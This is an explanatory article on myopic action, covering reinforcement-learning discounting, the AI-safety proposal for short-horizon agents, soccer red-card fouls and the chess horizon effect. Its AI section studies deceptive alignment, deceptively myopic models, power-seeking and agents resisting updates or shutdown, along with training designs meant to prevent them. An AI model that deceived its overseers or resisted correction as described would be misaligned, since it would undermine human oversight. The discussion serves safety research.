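# Myopic action: how locally sensible choices defeat long-term goals, and the case for short-sighted AI agents

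## What makes an action short-sighted, and why some researchers want agents that are

A myopic action serves a goal in the short term but damages the same goal in the long term. A classic example is eating the seed corn, which leaves nothing to plant. The word comes from the medical name for short-sightedness, and in economics, psychology and computer science it usually describes the fault of a person, firm or program that gives too little weight to what happens later.

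In AI safety, "myopic" can also describe a desirable property. Since 2019 a number of researchers have proposed building agents that are short-sighted on purpose, because they reason that an agent with no stake in the future has no reason to gather money, influence or protection from shutdown for later use. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay on the motives of AI systems, argues more broadly that safe systems do not need long-term goals that would stay benign however hard a system pursued them.

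### One act, several verdicts

An action is clever or foolish only relative to a goal. Giving up a queen to force checkmate is brilliant if the aim is to win, but a blunder if the aim is to keep pieces. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely), advises designers to reward a chess program only for winning. A program that is rewarded for captures may learn to take pieces even when that loses the game. It would then be playing well by the standard of its own rewards, but not by the standard of the designer, who wanted it to win.

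The verdict also depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead someone counts an action's consequences when choosing or scoring it. A soccer defender who gets a red card for fouling an attacker to stop a goal has done well if only the next minute counts, but perhaps badly if the rest of the match does too. The defender's aim is the same in both cases. Looking further ahead would correct this kind of myopic choice, but it would only make the chess program that maximizes captures better at planning them.

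### Steps, rewards and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning makes these ideas precise. At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. An episode is the series of steps whose rewards the training process adds up, such as one game of chess or one trip through a maze. Steps need not last a fixed length of time. A step can involve sending a voltage to a motor or deciding to go to graduate school.

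Some tasks have no natural end, and the sum of their rewards can then grow without limit. The textbook's remedy is to count later rewards for less. The discount factor γ (the chapter itself uses the name "discount rate") is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. The agent tries to maximize

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where R₁ is the reward for the present action. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and as 8.1 if it comes two steps later. An agent that receives 1 at every step for ever has a total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 at γ = 0.5, 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Engineers often read the same figure as a rough horizon in steps.

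When γ = 0, every term except R₁ vanishes. The agent then follows the greedy policy, taking the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. The textbook calls such an agent "myopic".

Acting greedily can reduce an agent's total reward only when its actions affect what it can earn later. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects soda cans and whose battery is either high or low. When the battery is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1, recharging gives 0, and running out of battery, which means someone has to rescue the robot, gives −3. If waiting brings in any cans, a greedy robot never recharges, because waiting has a higher expected immediate reward. It keeps waiting or risks a search on a low battery, even though one step without reward would give it a full battery and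 let it search safely.

### Where the better choice changes sides

Suppose an agent has two options. Option A pays 3 now and lowers every later payment by 0.5. Option B pays 1 now and leaves later payments alone. The advantage of A is 2, and it comes at once. Its cost is a loss of 0.5 at each later step, and with discounting those losses add up to

0.5γ + 0.5γ² + 0.5γ³ + … = 0.5γ/(1 − γ)

So A is better only if 2 exceeds 0.5γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 2 − 2γ > 0.5γ, or γ < 0.8.

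A fixed cutoff with no discounting before it produces the same pattern. If an agent counts the present payment and the next three, A is worth 0.5 more than B. If it counts the next four, the options are worth the same, and if it counts five or more, B is worth more.

A and B stay the same as γ changes, so A is short-sighted only by the standard of someone more patient than the agent that takes it. This leaves open how patient the standard ought to be. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, defines myopic discount factors relative to one possible standard, the Blackwell optimal policy, which remains best for every discount factor close enough to 1. In the example, this policy picks B. It is a natural benchmark for an agent that will run indefinitely, but much less so for one whose task ends in a few days.

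### The same arithmetic applied to power

In the reverse case, an agent gives up 2 now for something that yields 0.5 at every later step for ever, such as a server, an investment or a say over its own maintenance. This is a small instance of power-seeking, which means acquiring resources, influence or protection from shutdown because they help with later goals of almost any kind. The trade is worthwhile only if 0.5γ/(1 − γ) exceeds 2, that is, if γ is above 0.8.

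| γ | Value now of 0.5 at every later step | Better option | Is the power worth 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | A | No |
| 0.8 | 2 | Level | Break-even |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | B | Yes |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | B | Yes |

The threshold is the same because both choices are between the same present gain and the same future income. Option A takes the gain and gives up the income, while buying the power does the reverse. An agent impatient enough to take A is therefore too impatient to buy the power.

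This is the core of the safety argument for short horizons. Power is mostly useful later, and an agent that gives no weight to later steps has nothing to set against the price. Part of the appeal is that the argument does not require the agent to have good goals. Whatever the rewards are for, a low enough γ removes the reason to invest in getting more of them. (Researchers have proved formal theorems on when the best policy gathers power, but the basic argument needs none of them.)

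The figure of 0.8, however, depends on the numbers in the example. If an agent gives up c units of reward now to acquire power and gains y at each later step, acquiring power is worthwhile when γ is above c/(c + y). Raising y from 0.5 to 10 lowers the threshold from 0.8 to about 0.17. An agent with γ = 0.5 would then acquire the power and would also take option A, making it both power-seeking and wasteful. A more capable agent presumably gives up less to get power and gains more from it, so the threshold moves in the wrong direction, falling as capability grows. Only γ = 0 rules out acquiring power for every positive c, and only if the gain comes in a later step than the sacrifice.

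### How a textbook word became a safety proposal

Myopia was a common term in reinforcement learning before alignment researchers adopted it. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone studied agents that learn from rewards given by people, and called an agent myopic if it heavily discounts future reward. As their title suggests, they were looking for a way to overcome myopia.

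On LessWrong, a forum where much early alignment work appeared, the topic page *Myopia* lists a post from February 2019 on limiting the context of an artificial general intelligence in time. A definition came on 22 August of that year. evhub (2019), in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, called an agent myopic if it thinks only about giving the best answer to the one question it has received, and leaves long-term consequences out of account. (The name is the forum handle of the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off.)

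The worry behind the post was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal once people trust it. Like buying power in the example above, this means forgoing its own goal for now in return for more freedom to pursue it later. A model therefore has a reason to deceive only if it gains from cooperating first and defecting later, and evhub argued that a myopic agent does not. He did not think myopia was enough for safety, and wanted to combine it with a task whose goal was itself safe and with adversarial training, which searches for inputs on which a model goes wrong.

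Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, raised one of two objections in the comments under the post. He pointed out that a system with a horizon of one second would use up all the world's resources in the first half-second if that helped it in the second half, and he asked how short a horizon would be short enough. This is a strong objection to any horizon measured in time. It is weaker against a limit on scope, where the agent considers only one question, but then someone has to show that the limit holds.

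The other objection came from a commenter called TurnTrout, who thought that myopia had "the wrong shape" for the problem. If the danger is that a model gains power, he suggested, designers could penalize it for becoming more able to achieve its objective. He expected this to reduce capability less than myopia would. evhub replied that how much myopia reduces capability depends on the task. His example was a model that learns to imitate a human who can consult that same model. A far-sighted version might give the human a blank answer, because the human alone would be easier to predict than the human with its advice. A myopic version has no reason to make its later work easier, so it gives a useful answer. In that scheme, myopia helps performance as well as safety. The argument does not extend to tasks where the agent has to learn a long plan for itself.

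### Three causes of the same behaviour

An observer who sees an agent take option A and knows about the later losses still does not know why the agent took it.

One possibility is that the agent does not foresee the losses because its search or its model of the world stops too soon, as in a chess program that calculates a fixed number of moves ahead. Such an agent may still value later rewards, with a discount factor of 0.99 for example, and would switch to B if it could see further ahead.

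The agent may also foresee the losses but give them no weight. In that case, it would still take A even if it predicted the later payments more accurately.

The score may also arrive before the losses do. If a training process gives the reward right after the first payment, it reinforces A, regardless of what the agent could have foreseen or the designers intended. The same problem arises when people rate a chatbot's advice on the spot, because they cannot yet report how the advice worked out.

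These cases call for different remedies (more foresight, different values and later scoring, respectively) and have different implications for safety. The argument about power requires an agent that does not value later consequences. An agent that values them but fails to foresee them may start to gather power as soon as its predictions improve. An agent whose training scores its actions before the later consequences arrive may still come to value those consequences. Much of the disagreement over myopia comes from confusing these cases. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), a forum post by the writer janus, similarly distinguishes whether a large language model thinks about the future, whether it values the future, and whether its training data depend on its own actions. According to janus, only some of the properties called myopia might rule out deceptive alignment.

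### Short-sighted training and short-sighted agents

Myopic training reinforces an action only for its immediate or near-term reward. An agent has myopic cognition if its own decision-making gives no weight to later consequences. According to *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), "Myopic training might produce myopic cognition, but it is not sufficient."

The gap exists because training acts on behaviour. Two models could give equally good answers for different reasons. One model's only goal is to answer the current question well. The other has a goal years away, and answers well because good answers keep it in use until it can act on that goal. Both receive the same score on every question, so the training process has no basis for favouring the model with the short horizon. In *Partial Agency*, a September 2019 post on the then-new notion of myopia, Demski suggested that a trained model that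 runs its own internal search for ways to reach a goal could respond myopically throughout training while holding less myopic values. evhub had conceded much the same in his replies, warning that a capable model might be deceptively myopic.

Myopic training does push networks somewhat toward myopic behavior, though, and *Partial Agency* describes a mechanism. A neural network that learns from questions one at a time might be able to give a slightly worse answer to the first question in a way that makes the second much easier. Training would penalize the parts of the network responsible for the worse first answer. On the second question, it would reward whichever parts produce the good answer, and these need not be the parts that made the question easy. The manipulative pattern therefore weakens relative to patterns that simply answer the first question well.

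Demski thought manipulation would be fragile under these conditions but not impossible. The same parts of a model might happen both to set up the easy question and to benefit from it. A model with an internal search is the worrying case, because all the credit goes to one coherent structure that can carry a plan from one question to the next. More broadly, he thought learning tends towards myopia by default, because it depends on repeating similar trials and getting feedback on each. He saw even the discount factor as a soft episode boundary, since rewards far enough away count for so little that they might as well belong to another episode. The post is labelled "very rough intuitions", and its argument is about what training discourages while it is under way, so it cannot settle which goals a very capable model ends up with.

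Myopic training can also produce far-sighted behaviour. An agent trained at γ = 0 responds only to its immediate score, but the overseer (the person or system that judges its actions and supplies the reward) can include future consequences in that score. In the earlier choice between A and B, an overseer who discounts at 0.9 and foresees the later losses scores A at 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 and B at 1, so a greedy agent picks B. Google DeepMind adopted this combination for *MONA* (2025), a training method that the paper's abstract describes as "short-sighted optimization with far-sighted reward".

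The arrangement answers the obvious complaint that short-sighted agents would be useless for anything that takes planning, but the overseer now has to foresee what the agent no longer learns from experience. If the overseer's scores equalled the exact long-run value of every action, the greedy agent would behave just as a far-sighted agent with the overseer's values would, including acquiring power wherever the overseer thought it worthwhile. People would then depend on the overseer's judgement for protection. Myopic training protects them more narrowly, by giving the agent no extra reward for a plan whose payoff the overseer did not foresee and approve step by step.

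*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) uses short-sightedness for a narrower purpose. It aims for an agent that pursues any given goal as effectively as before but has no incentive to stop people from updating it. The designers first let the agent reject updates without penalty. It then has no reason to avoid them by roundabout means, such as hiding information or disabling a control, and outright rejection is the only form of resistance left. Next, they have the agent myopically optimize a prediction of how well the original goal would fare if the agent rejected updates. Because the prediction accounts for the long-term goal, the agent can serve that goal without optimizing over the long term itself. The agent takes the actions the prediction favours but does not actually reject the updates, which removes the last form of resistance.

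Myopic cognition is hard to check for. Good behaviour on a sample of inputs proves little, because a patient deceiver would also behave well on them, and nobody can test every input. evhub therefore looked for a property that an inspector could find inside the model. He proposed a barrier in the model's internal picture of the world that its search for good actions does not cross. He called it a "stop gradient", after a machine learning device that blocks the training signal from passing through part of a network. An inspector would need to know what such a barrier looks like, but in 2021 *Open Problems with Myopia* still described the precise nature of myopic cognition as unclear.

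## The soccer foul that stops a goal and costs a red card

An attacker has run past the last defender and has only the goalkeeper to beat. The defender can still grab the attacker's shirt. If he does so outside the penalty area, the attack ends and the other team gets a free kick, but the referee shows him a red card. He has to leave the field, and his team plays ten against eleven for the rest of the match. If he lets the attacker go, the attacker may score, but the defender's team keeps all its players.

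As with option A in the previous section, the foul brings an immediate benefit and a later disadvantage, but a match has a fixed end, so the calculation needs no discount factor. The disadvantage depends on how long the team must play with one player fewer, so the same foul can be a mistake in the tenth minute and a good choice in the eightieth.

### The decision rule and the Dutch estimate

Let p be the chance that the attacker scores if nobody stops him, G the harm to the defender's team of conceding a goal, and C(t) the harm of playing a man short from minute t to the end. Leaving the free kick aside for now, the foul pays when

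p × G > C(t)

C(t) falls to zero as the match nears its end, so for any probability of a goal, there is a minute after which the foul is the better choice. The more likely the goal, the earlier that minute comes.

Geert Ridder, J. S. Cramer and P. Hopstaken estimated these minutes in *Down to Ten* (1994). The mathematician Haigh reports in *On the ball* (2002) that they collected 340 Dutch professional matches in which one team lost one player, though one later paper gives 140. They assumed that goals arrive at random at some average rate, so the number of goals follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is m, the chance of exactly k goals is e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k!. Haigh notes that goals become more common late in a match and that matches with many goals so far tend to produce more, but he considers both departures from this pattern secondary.

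A bad team may both concede more goals and get more red cards, so the researchers needed a way to separate the card's effect from the team's quality. Caliendo and Radic (2006), in *Ten Do It Better, Do They?*, set out the solution in equations. Suppose an average team would score A goals before the minute of the card and B goals after it. A team of strength s then expects sA goals before the card and sθB after it, where θ is the factor by which the card changes its scoring rate. The expected share of its goals that come after the card is

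sθB / (sA + sθB) = θB / (A + θB)

The strength s cancels because the method compares each team with itself. If A and B are equal and the card has no effect, half the team's goals should come after the card. If θ is 1.88, the share rises to about 65%.

That was roughly the Dutch result for the teams with eleven players. Červený, van Ours and van Tuijl (2016), in *Effects of a Red Card on Goal-Scoring in World Cup Football Matches*, report that these teams scored at an 88% higher rate after the card, while the rate of the ten-man teams did not change. Haigh's summary differs on the second point and has the ten-man teams scoring less. He gives these crossover times for a defender who wants only to maximize his team's chance of winning or drawing:

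| Chance that the attacker scores | Minute from which the foul pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16 |
| 60% | 48 |
| 30% | 71 |

Even good players miss, so few chances come close to 100%. Haigh concludes that a player who gets sent off for such a foul before half-time has probably miscalculated. The player may have misjudged how much playing with ten would hurt his team, or thought only about stopping the goal. The table leaves out fines and suspensions from later matches, and including them would make every crossover time later.

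### How much a red card costs

Goals are rare, so a few hundred matches give only a rough measure of a red card's effect. Vecer, Kopriva and Ichiba (2009), in *Estimating the Effect of the Red Card in Soccer*, instead used bets on the 2006 World Cup and the 2008 European Championship. Bookmakers update their odds on the next goal throughout a match, and a sudden change after a red card gives the market's estimate of the card's effect. By this measure, the scoring rate of the ten-man team fell significantly and that of its opponents rose slightly.

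This is almost the reverse of the Dutch result. The difference matters to a defender whose team is one goal ahead. A card that mainly reduces his own team's scoring does little harm, because the team can win without another goal, but one that mainly helps the opponents score endangers the lead. Odds have the advantage of changing even when nobody scores, but they measure what bettors expect, not what happens on the field.

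According to an old piece of soccer folklore, "ten do it better" because the remaining players try harder. Caliendo and Radic tested this on World Cup matches from 1930 to 2002. Using the Dutch method on the 68 usable matches, they found that both teams scored a little less after a card, but neither change was statistically significant. In a second model that also accounted for the score and the minute, early cards did hurt the team that lost a player. A team reduced to ten in the 15th minute went on to score about one goal fewer than its opponents. From about half-time onwards, a card made no real difference to the outcome.

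Data from later World Cups gave different results. Červený and colleagues analysed 320 matches from 1998 to 2014, with 84 first red cards. They estimated scoring rates over the course of each match, so they could include matches in which a team never scored, which the Dutch method has to exclude. A red card raised the opponents' scoring rate by about 120% and lowered the ten-man team's by 47%. When the card came after the 75th minute, the opponents scored at about four times the normal rate. That estimate is based on only 26 cards, but it is a reason to doubt that each minute with ten players does the team equal harm.

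The main difficulty for all these studies is that red cards are not random. In Caliendo and Radic's data, the team that lost a player was already behind in 40.7% of cases and ahead in only 9.3%. Červený and colleagues estimated that each additional goal of lead cut a team's rate of red cards by about 75%. *Strategic behaviour and risk taking in football*, which combines a game-theoretic model with English league data, suggests that this is because trailing teams accept a higher risk of a red card for a better chance to score.

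A simple comparison therefore treats trouble that began before the card as an effect of the card. In the *Racing Post*, Pullein looked at matches with exactly one red card across 22 Premier League seasons. The teams that lost a player scored 40% of the goals before the card and 25% of those after it. Comparing the 25% with an even 50% would overstate the change by 10 percentage points.

Mechtel, Brändle and colleagues (2010), in *Red Cards*, studied 3,060 German Bundesliga matches from ten seasons. Before any controls, a red card was associated with a final score 0.99 goals worse for home teams and 0.78 worse for away teams. When the researchers controlled for the strength of both teams and the score at the time of the card, the figures fell to 0.60 and 0.16. De Meyere, Vanruymbeke and Baert (2018), in *Player Dismissal and Full Time Results in the UEFA Champions League*, found the same pattern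 in 2,023 European club matches. A card worsened the final score by 0.70 goals for home teams. For away teams, the estimate fell from 0.37 to 0.11 when they controlled for the score at the time of the card, and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Mechtel and colleagues went further and concluded that a red card after about the 70th minute helps away teams. They explain this by saying that the remaining players try harder and that defending, which away teams do more of, is simpler to reorganize. There is reason to doubt this conclusion, because their equation implies that a red card at the final whistle, when no time is left for it to affect play, gains an away team about half a goal and loses a home team half a goal. The straight line they fitted through cards at all stages of the match probably fails near the end, or their controls missed some differences between matches.

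The evidence that early red cards hurt a team is good, especially for home teams. It is much less certain how much a late red card hurts an away team. If the harm is as small as these two studies suggest, an away defender should be willing to foul earlier than the Dutch table implies.

### A worked example

*DOGSO and Punishment*, by the football analytics company StatsBomb, provides values that make the choice easy to calculate (DOGSO stands for denying an obvious goal-scoring opportunity). It measures everything in expected goals, so a 48% chance of scoring counts as 0.48 goals. It uses that value for an attacker alone with the goalkeeper, based on the shoot-outs that an American league used to settle drawn matches between 1977 and 1984. Players started 35 yards from goal, had five seconds to shoot, and scored about 48% of the time.

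StatsBomb estimated the effect of a red card from 204 Premier League matches with exactly one dismissal. A card in the first minute would worsen the team's goal difference by 1.08, with the opponents scoring 0.61 more goals and the ten-man team 0.47 fewer. Racing Post's *Don’t expect a deluge of goals after a red card* likewise puts the loss from playing a whole match with ten men at about one goal. Mark Taylor, another analyst, had estimated 1.45.

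If the cost falls evenly over 90 minutes, a card in minute t costs 1.08 × (90 − t)/90 goals. The foul breaks even when

1.08 × (90 − t)/90 = 0.48

which gives 90 − t = 40, or t = 50. On these assumptions, a foul outside the area pays from about minute 50.

StatsBomb nevertheless advises defenders to wait until at least an hour has passed. One reason is that goals become more frequent as a match goes on, which *Temporal dynamics of goal scoring in soccer* (2025) confirmed in 3,433 matches from 21 leagues and competitions. The last 40 minutes therefore account for a disproportionate share of the harm a red card does to the team. Caliendo and Radic's goal counts allow a rough correction. Their data include 1,861 World Cup goals scored in normal time, 1,047 of them after half-time and 725 after the 60th minute. If the harm from a red card follows the same pattern, the break-even point moves from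 minute 50 to about minute 55.

The free kick accounts for some of the rest. StatsBomb leaves it out, but it gives the opponents a shot at goal or a dangerous cross in place of the chance they lost. If we assume the kick is worth 0.05 goals, the foul saves only 0.43 goals and breaks even at about minute 59. Taylor's higher estimate of the card's harm would push that point later still. The Dutch table, which uses different matches and has a different aim, gives a similar time. Linear interpolation between its entries for 60% and 30% gives about minute 57 for a 48% chance.

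### Why the score matters

Expected goals count every goal equally, but teams want to win, and some goals improve their chances more than others. In Červený and colleagues' World Cup data, a team that scored one goal had a 22% chance of winning, compared with 68% for two goals and 95% for three. The second goal therefore raised the chance of winning by more than twice as much as the first.

The same applies to the foul. Suppose two equal teams each score at an average rate of 1.3 goals per 90 minutes, in line with the totals Haigh reports for English matches. In minute 50, an attacker has a 48% chance of scoring, and a red card changes both teams' scoring rates by StatsBomb's amounts, spread evenly over the match. In expected goals, the foul exactly breaks even. With 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw, the Poisson model gives these expected points for the defender's team:

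| Score for the defender's team | If he fouls | If he lets the attacker shoot |
|---|---|---|
| One goal ahead | 1.94 | 1.84 |
| Level | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| One goal behind | 0.20 | 0.27 |

A team that is ahead should take the card, because it needs to prevent goals more than it needs to score them. A team that is behind needs all its players to catch up. Vecer and colleagues likewise found that the best time to commit the foul depends on the score.

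Whether to foul also depends on the team's aim. When the match is level, fouling gives a 55% chance of avoiding defeat, against 51% for letting the attacker shoot, so a team that needs only a draw to qualify should foul. Letting the attacker shoot earns slightly more points on average, which makes it the better choice for a team collecting points over a long season. Both teams are considering the whole match, so neither is being short-sighted.

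### Inside the penalty area

A foul in the penalty area gives the opponents a penalty kick, which is worth about 0.75 goals because players score roughly three out of four. An ordinary one-on-one is worth less, at 0.48 goals. When StatsBomb did its calculation, the defender also got a red card and a suspension, and critics called the combination the "triple punishment". Early in a match, the expected loss from the penalty and the card together was almost four times the value of the chance the foul stopped.

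Giving away a penalty to stop an attacker with a 95% chance of scoring saves 0.2 goals on average. If the harm from being a player short is spread evenly over the match, the red card loses the team fewer goals than that only when it comes in the last 17 minutes or so.

A rule change for the 2016/17 season required referees to show only a yellow card if the defender had conceded the penalty while trying to play the ball. Pulling, pushing or deliberately handling the ball to stop an obvious chance still brought a red card. In *Red cards down 21.4% in last decade*, McLoughlin (2023) counted red cards in 19,985 matches from Europe's five biggest leagues and found they fell by 16.34% that season, the largest fall in any season he studied. The timing fits the new rule, though a count of all red cards cannot show how much of the fall came from this kind of foul.

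A defender who makes a genuine tackle then no longer has to consider a red card. He should still let an ordinary one-on-one go ahead, since a penalty is more likely to produce a goal (0.75) than the one-on-one is (0.48), but his team now benefits if he stops a near-certain goal at any point in the match. StatsBomb foresaw this when European soccer's federation, UEFA, was pressing for the change, and wanted to keep the full punishment for stopping near-certain goals.

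It also suggested that under the new rule, a defender early in the match should let the attacker enter the area before bringing him down, because a penalty hurts the team less than playing with ten for most of the match. That is true, but on StatsBomb's own figures, letting him shoot hurts the team less than either. The advice makes sense only if the attacker's chance of scoring rises above 75% as he gets closer to goal.

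### Suárez on the goal line

The best-known example of such a trade is Uruguayan forward Luis Suárez's handball against Ghana in a World Cup quarter-final on 2 July 2010. The teams were level at 1–1 in the last minute of extra time. According to Scroll.in, Uruguay's goalkeeper came out for the ball and missed it. Stephen Appiah of Ghana shot, and Suárez blocked the ball on the line with his shin. Dominic Adiyiah headed the rebound towards the goal, and Suárez swatted it away with his hands.

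The referee sent Suárez off and gave Ghana a penalty. According to Sports Illustrated (2020), he was walking down the tunnel when he heard the roar as Asamoah Gyan's kick hit the crossbar. Uruguay then won the penalty shoot-out and reached the semi-final.

For a player who wanted to win that match, the decision was clearly right. Without the handball, Ghana would almost certainly have scored, with no time left for Uruguay to reply. The handball gave Uruguay about a one-in-eight chance of winning, since Gyan had about a one-in-four chance of missing the penalty and Uruguay then had perhaps an even chance in the shoot-out. The red card did Uruguay little harm because the match was practically over, although the team lost one of its possible penalty takers. StatsBomb also thought Suárez had done the right thing.

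The foul also had a downside later in the tournament, because Suárez was suspended for the semi-final, which Uruguay lost 3–2 to the Netherlands. It still made sense, because Uruguay would not have reached the semi-final if Adiyiah's header had gone in. The same foul could easily have been a mistake in a group match if Uruguay had already qualified, because Suárez would then have missed a knockout match to prevent a goal that hardly mattered.

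Suárez's own interests are harder to weigh. He gave up a World Cup semi-final, and his reputation has suffered ever since. GOAL quotes a speaker who calls him a hero in Uruguay and acknowledges that others see him as a cheat. DW's *World Cup 2022* (2022) found that many Ghanaians were still angry twelve years later, when the two countries were about to meet again. Ghana had lost the chance to become the first African team in a World Cup semi-final. A player who cared most about his team would have done what Suárez did, though he might have let the ball go in if he had cared more about how people abroad remembered him.

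Suárez's reputation also depended partly on luck. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, thought people would probably have laughed off the handball if Gyan had scored the penalty. Gyan's miss made the handball more successful and more notorious. But Suárez had to decide before anyone knew where the penalty would go, so the miss doesn't change how wise or unfair his choice was.

Looking further ahead cannot settle whether the foul was unfair. Fox Sports' *World Cup's 101 Most Memorable Moments* calls the act unsporting and its logic sound, which is consistent because fairness and winning are different goals. Suárez refused to apologize, pointing out that he had taken a red card, that the referee had given a penalty, and that he was not the one who missed it. His argument implies that the punishment settled the matter. His critics can reply that the rules forbid a forward from stopping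 the ball with his hands, and that accepting the punishment does not make the foul legitimate.

The punishment was also too light to deter him. Ghana lost an almost certain goal and got a penalty kick worth about 0.75 goals on average. Eight years earlier, Haigh had proposed letting referees award a penalty, or even a goal, whenever a defender is sent off for stopping a clear chance. If the referee could have awarded the goal, Uruguay would have lost a player for the handball and still conceded.

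## The chess program that postpones a loss by making it worse

A chess program has to stop calculating long before the game ends, and nothing after that point affects its choice. As a result, an early program that was certain to lose a piece would first throw away a pawn, then perhaps a rook, to postpone the loss, and then lose the piece anyway.

Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a former world champion of correspondence chess, named this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). Other programmers had noticed such behaviour since at least 1952, but he was the first to work out its causes.

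### Why the search has to stop

A chess program looks ahead a fixed number of plies, where a ply is one move by one side. It goes through its own moves, the opponent's replies, its replies to those, and so on. It scores the positions at the end with an evaluation function, which mostly counts the pieces. Then it works backwards, assuming each side always picks the move that is best for itself.

A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average (Marsland, *Computer Chess and Search*, 1991). Searching three plies ahead therefore leads to about 43,000 final positions, and searching eight leads to more than 2 trillion. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot change the result, cuts the eight-ply figure to about 3 million at best, but every two extra plies still multiply the work by about 35.

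A program that searches to a fixed depth can misjudge a position when the last move falls in the middle of an exchange. If it looks only one ply ahead, it will take a defended rook with its queen, because it stops before the opponent takes the queen. Programmers therefore added a quiescence search, which continues from the last regular ply, usually considering only captures, and counts the pieces once the position is quiet.

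This prevents the simplest blunders, but the program now considers every legal move only until its main search ends. After that, it leaves out any threat that begins with a quiet move.

### A trapped bishop, move by move

The standard example comes from Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974). Friedel (2020) gives the moves in modern notation in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*. It is White's turn, and a black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black attacks it again by pushing a pawn to c4. The bishop can take that pawn, but the pawn on b5 then takes the bishop.

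On a common scale, a pawn is worth 1, a bishop 3.25 and a rook 5. Losing the bishop for a pawn leaves White 2.25 points worse off.

A program that searches three plies and then runs a quiescence search, which looks only at captures, will find this loss. It will also find a move that seems better, pushing a pawn to e5 to attack a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black does better to take the pawn. White then moves the bishop to b3, which ends the three plies. Black's next move, the pawn push to c4, is not a capture, so the quiescence search leaves it out. The program therefore counts the bishop as safe and the loss as 1 point.

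After White has given up the pawn, the program searches three plies from the new position and finds the bishop still in trouble. Losing the bishop now would bring White's total loss to 3.25. But White can also take a black bishop on d7 with a rook, let Black's knight recapture, and then retreat the threatened bishop to b3. Trading a rook for a bishop loses 1.75, for a total of 2.75, so the program makes the trade. Black then pushes its pawn to c4 and wins the bishop anyway.

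| White's first move | Score at 3 plies | Score at 5 plies | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat, losing the bishop for a pawn | −2.25 | −2.25 | −2.25 |
| Push the pawn to e5 | −1 | −2.75 | −5 |

The last figure is for the three-ply program, which goes on to sacrifice the rook. If White has no other ways to delay, a five-ply search avoids the whole sequence. It would need both sacrifices to push the bishop's loss beyond its search depth, and together they lose more material than the bishop's loss does.

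More generally, suppose a program faces a loss of L and needs k delaying moves, with costs c₁ to cₖ, to push it past the horizon. The delay looks worthwhile when

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ < L

A deeper search raises k, which usually makes the left side larger. But even a deep search can fail if each delay gives up little material and the threatened piece is valuable. Marsland describes a position, based on a study by Hermann Kaindl, in which a white bishop attacks Black's queen along a diagonal. Black can block the diagonal with a pawn, and when the bishop takes it, with another. An eight-ply search may find that Black keeps the queen by giving up four pawns. This scores better than losing the queen for the bishop immediately, a net loss of 5.75 pawns. If the queen falls afterwards, the total loss is 9.75 pawns.

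Berliner had seen programs postpone a loss this way for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind. Friedel gives a position from 1983 in which Black wins easily by giving up a doomed rook. Many programs of the time would instead have sacrificed four pawns trying to save it. They needed those pawns to win, so the game would have ended in a draw.

### Why the search finds these moves

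Every chess program misses some losses beyond its search depth. Robert Hyatt, who co-wrote Cray Blitz, the 1983 world computer chess champion, points out in *Re: What is horizon effect?* (2006) that the horizon effect involves more than missing these losses. The program compares a huge number of lines and picks the one with the highest score. If the score leaves out anything beyond the last ply, lines that push a loss past that point tend to score highest, so the search favours lines whose scores are wrong.

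An opponent who understands this can exploit it, as Friedel did against the CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer of 1983. In the endgame, he could take a knight with his king but would then lose to the computer's pawns, so he moved his king away instead. The computer now calculated that its winning plan would let him come back for the knight, and it gave up a pawn to delay the capture. Two moves later it gave up another, and Friedel had a draw.

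### The negative and positive forms

Berliner called the behaviour in these examples the negative horizon effect, in which a program delays a loss it cannot avoid. In the positive horizon effect, the program takes a gain too early, or seems to achieve something it cannot keep.

One of Berliner's positions for the positive form has a white pawn two squares from becoming a queen. A three-ply search finds that White can gain about 2 points by pushing the pawn one square, because Black has to take it with a knight, which White then captures. If White had played two quiet bishop moves first, it could have forced the pawn through to become a queen, a gain of about 8. The program misses this because the pawn would become a queen more than three plies ahead, beyond the end of its search.

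In another position, White wants a knight on e5, but Black can drive it away at once with a pawn. A program that searches five plies ahead first exchanges pawns and then rooks, which takes four plies, and puts the knight on e5 with the fifth. Black's pawn move comes on the sixth, beyond the search, so the program counts the knight as established. The exchanges achieve nothing, and White cannot take them back.

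Berliner thought the two forms needed different remedies. A program can avoid the negative form by checking whether the threat it has supposedly dealt with is still there. In the promotion example, he did not expect even a five-ply search to find the better plan. The program would need general knowledge, for example that a pawn close to promotion may be worth more if White waits.

### Searching further where it matters

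One remedy is to include more kinds of move in the quiescence search. Adding quiet pawn moves that attack a trapped piece would solve the bishop example. But the search has to end. UC Irvine's *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999), a set of lecture notes on programming board games, explains that captures are the usual choice because they run out as pieces leave the board, while checks to the king can go on forever. According to Marsland, the usual quiescence searches were poor at handling mate threats and forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once.

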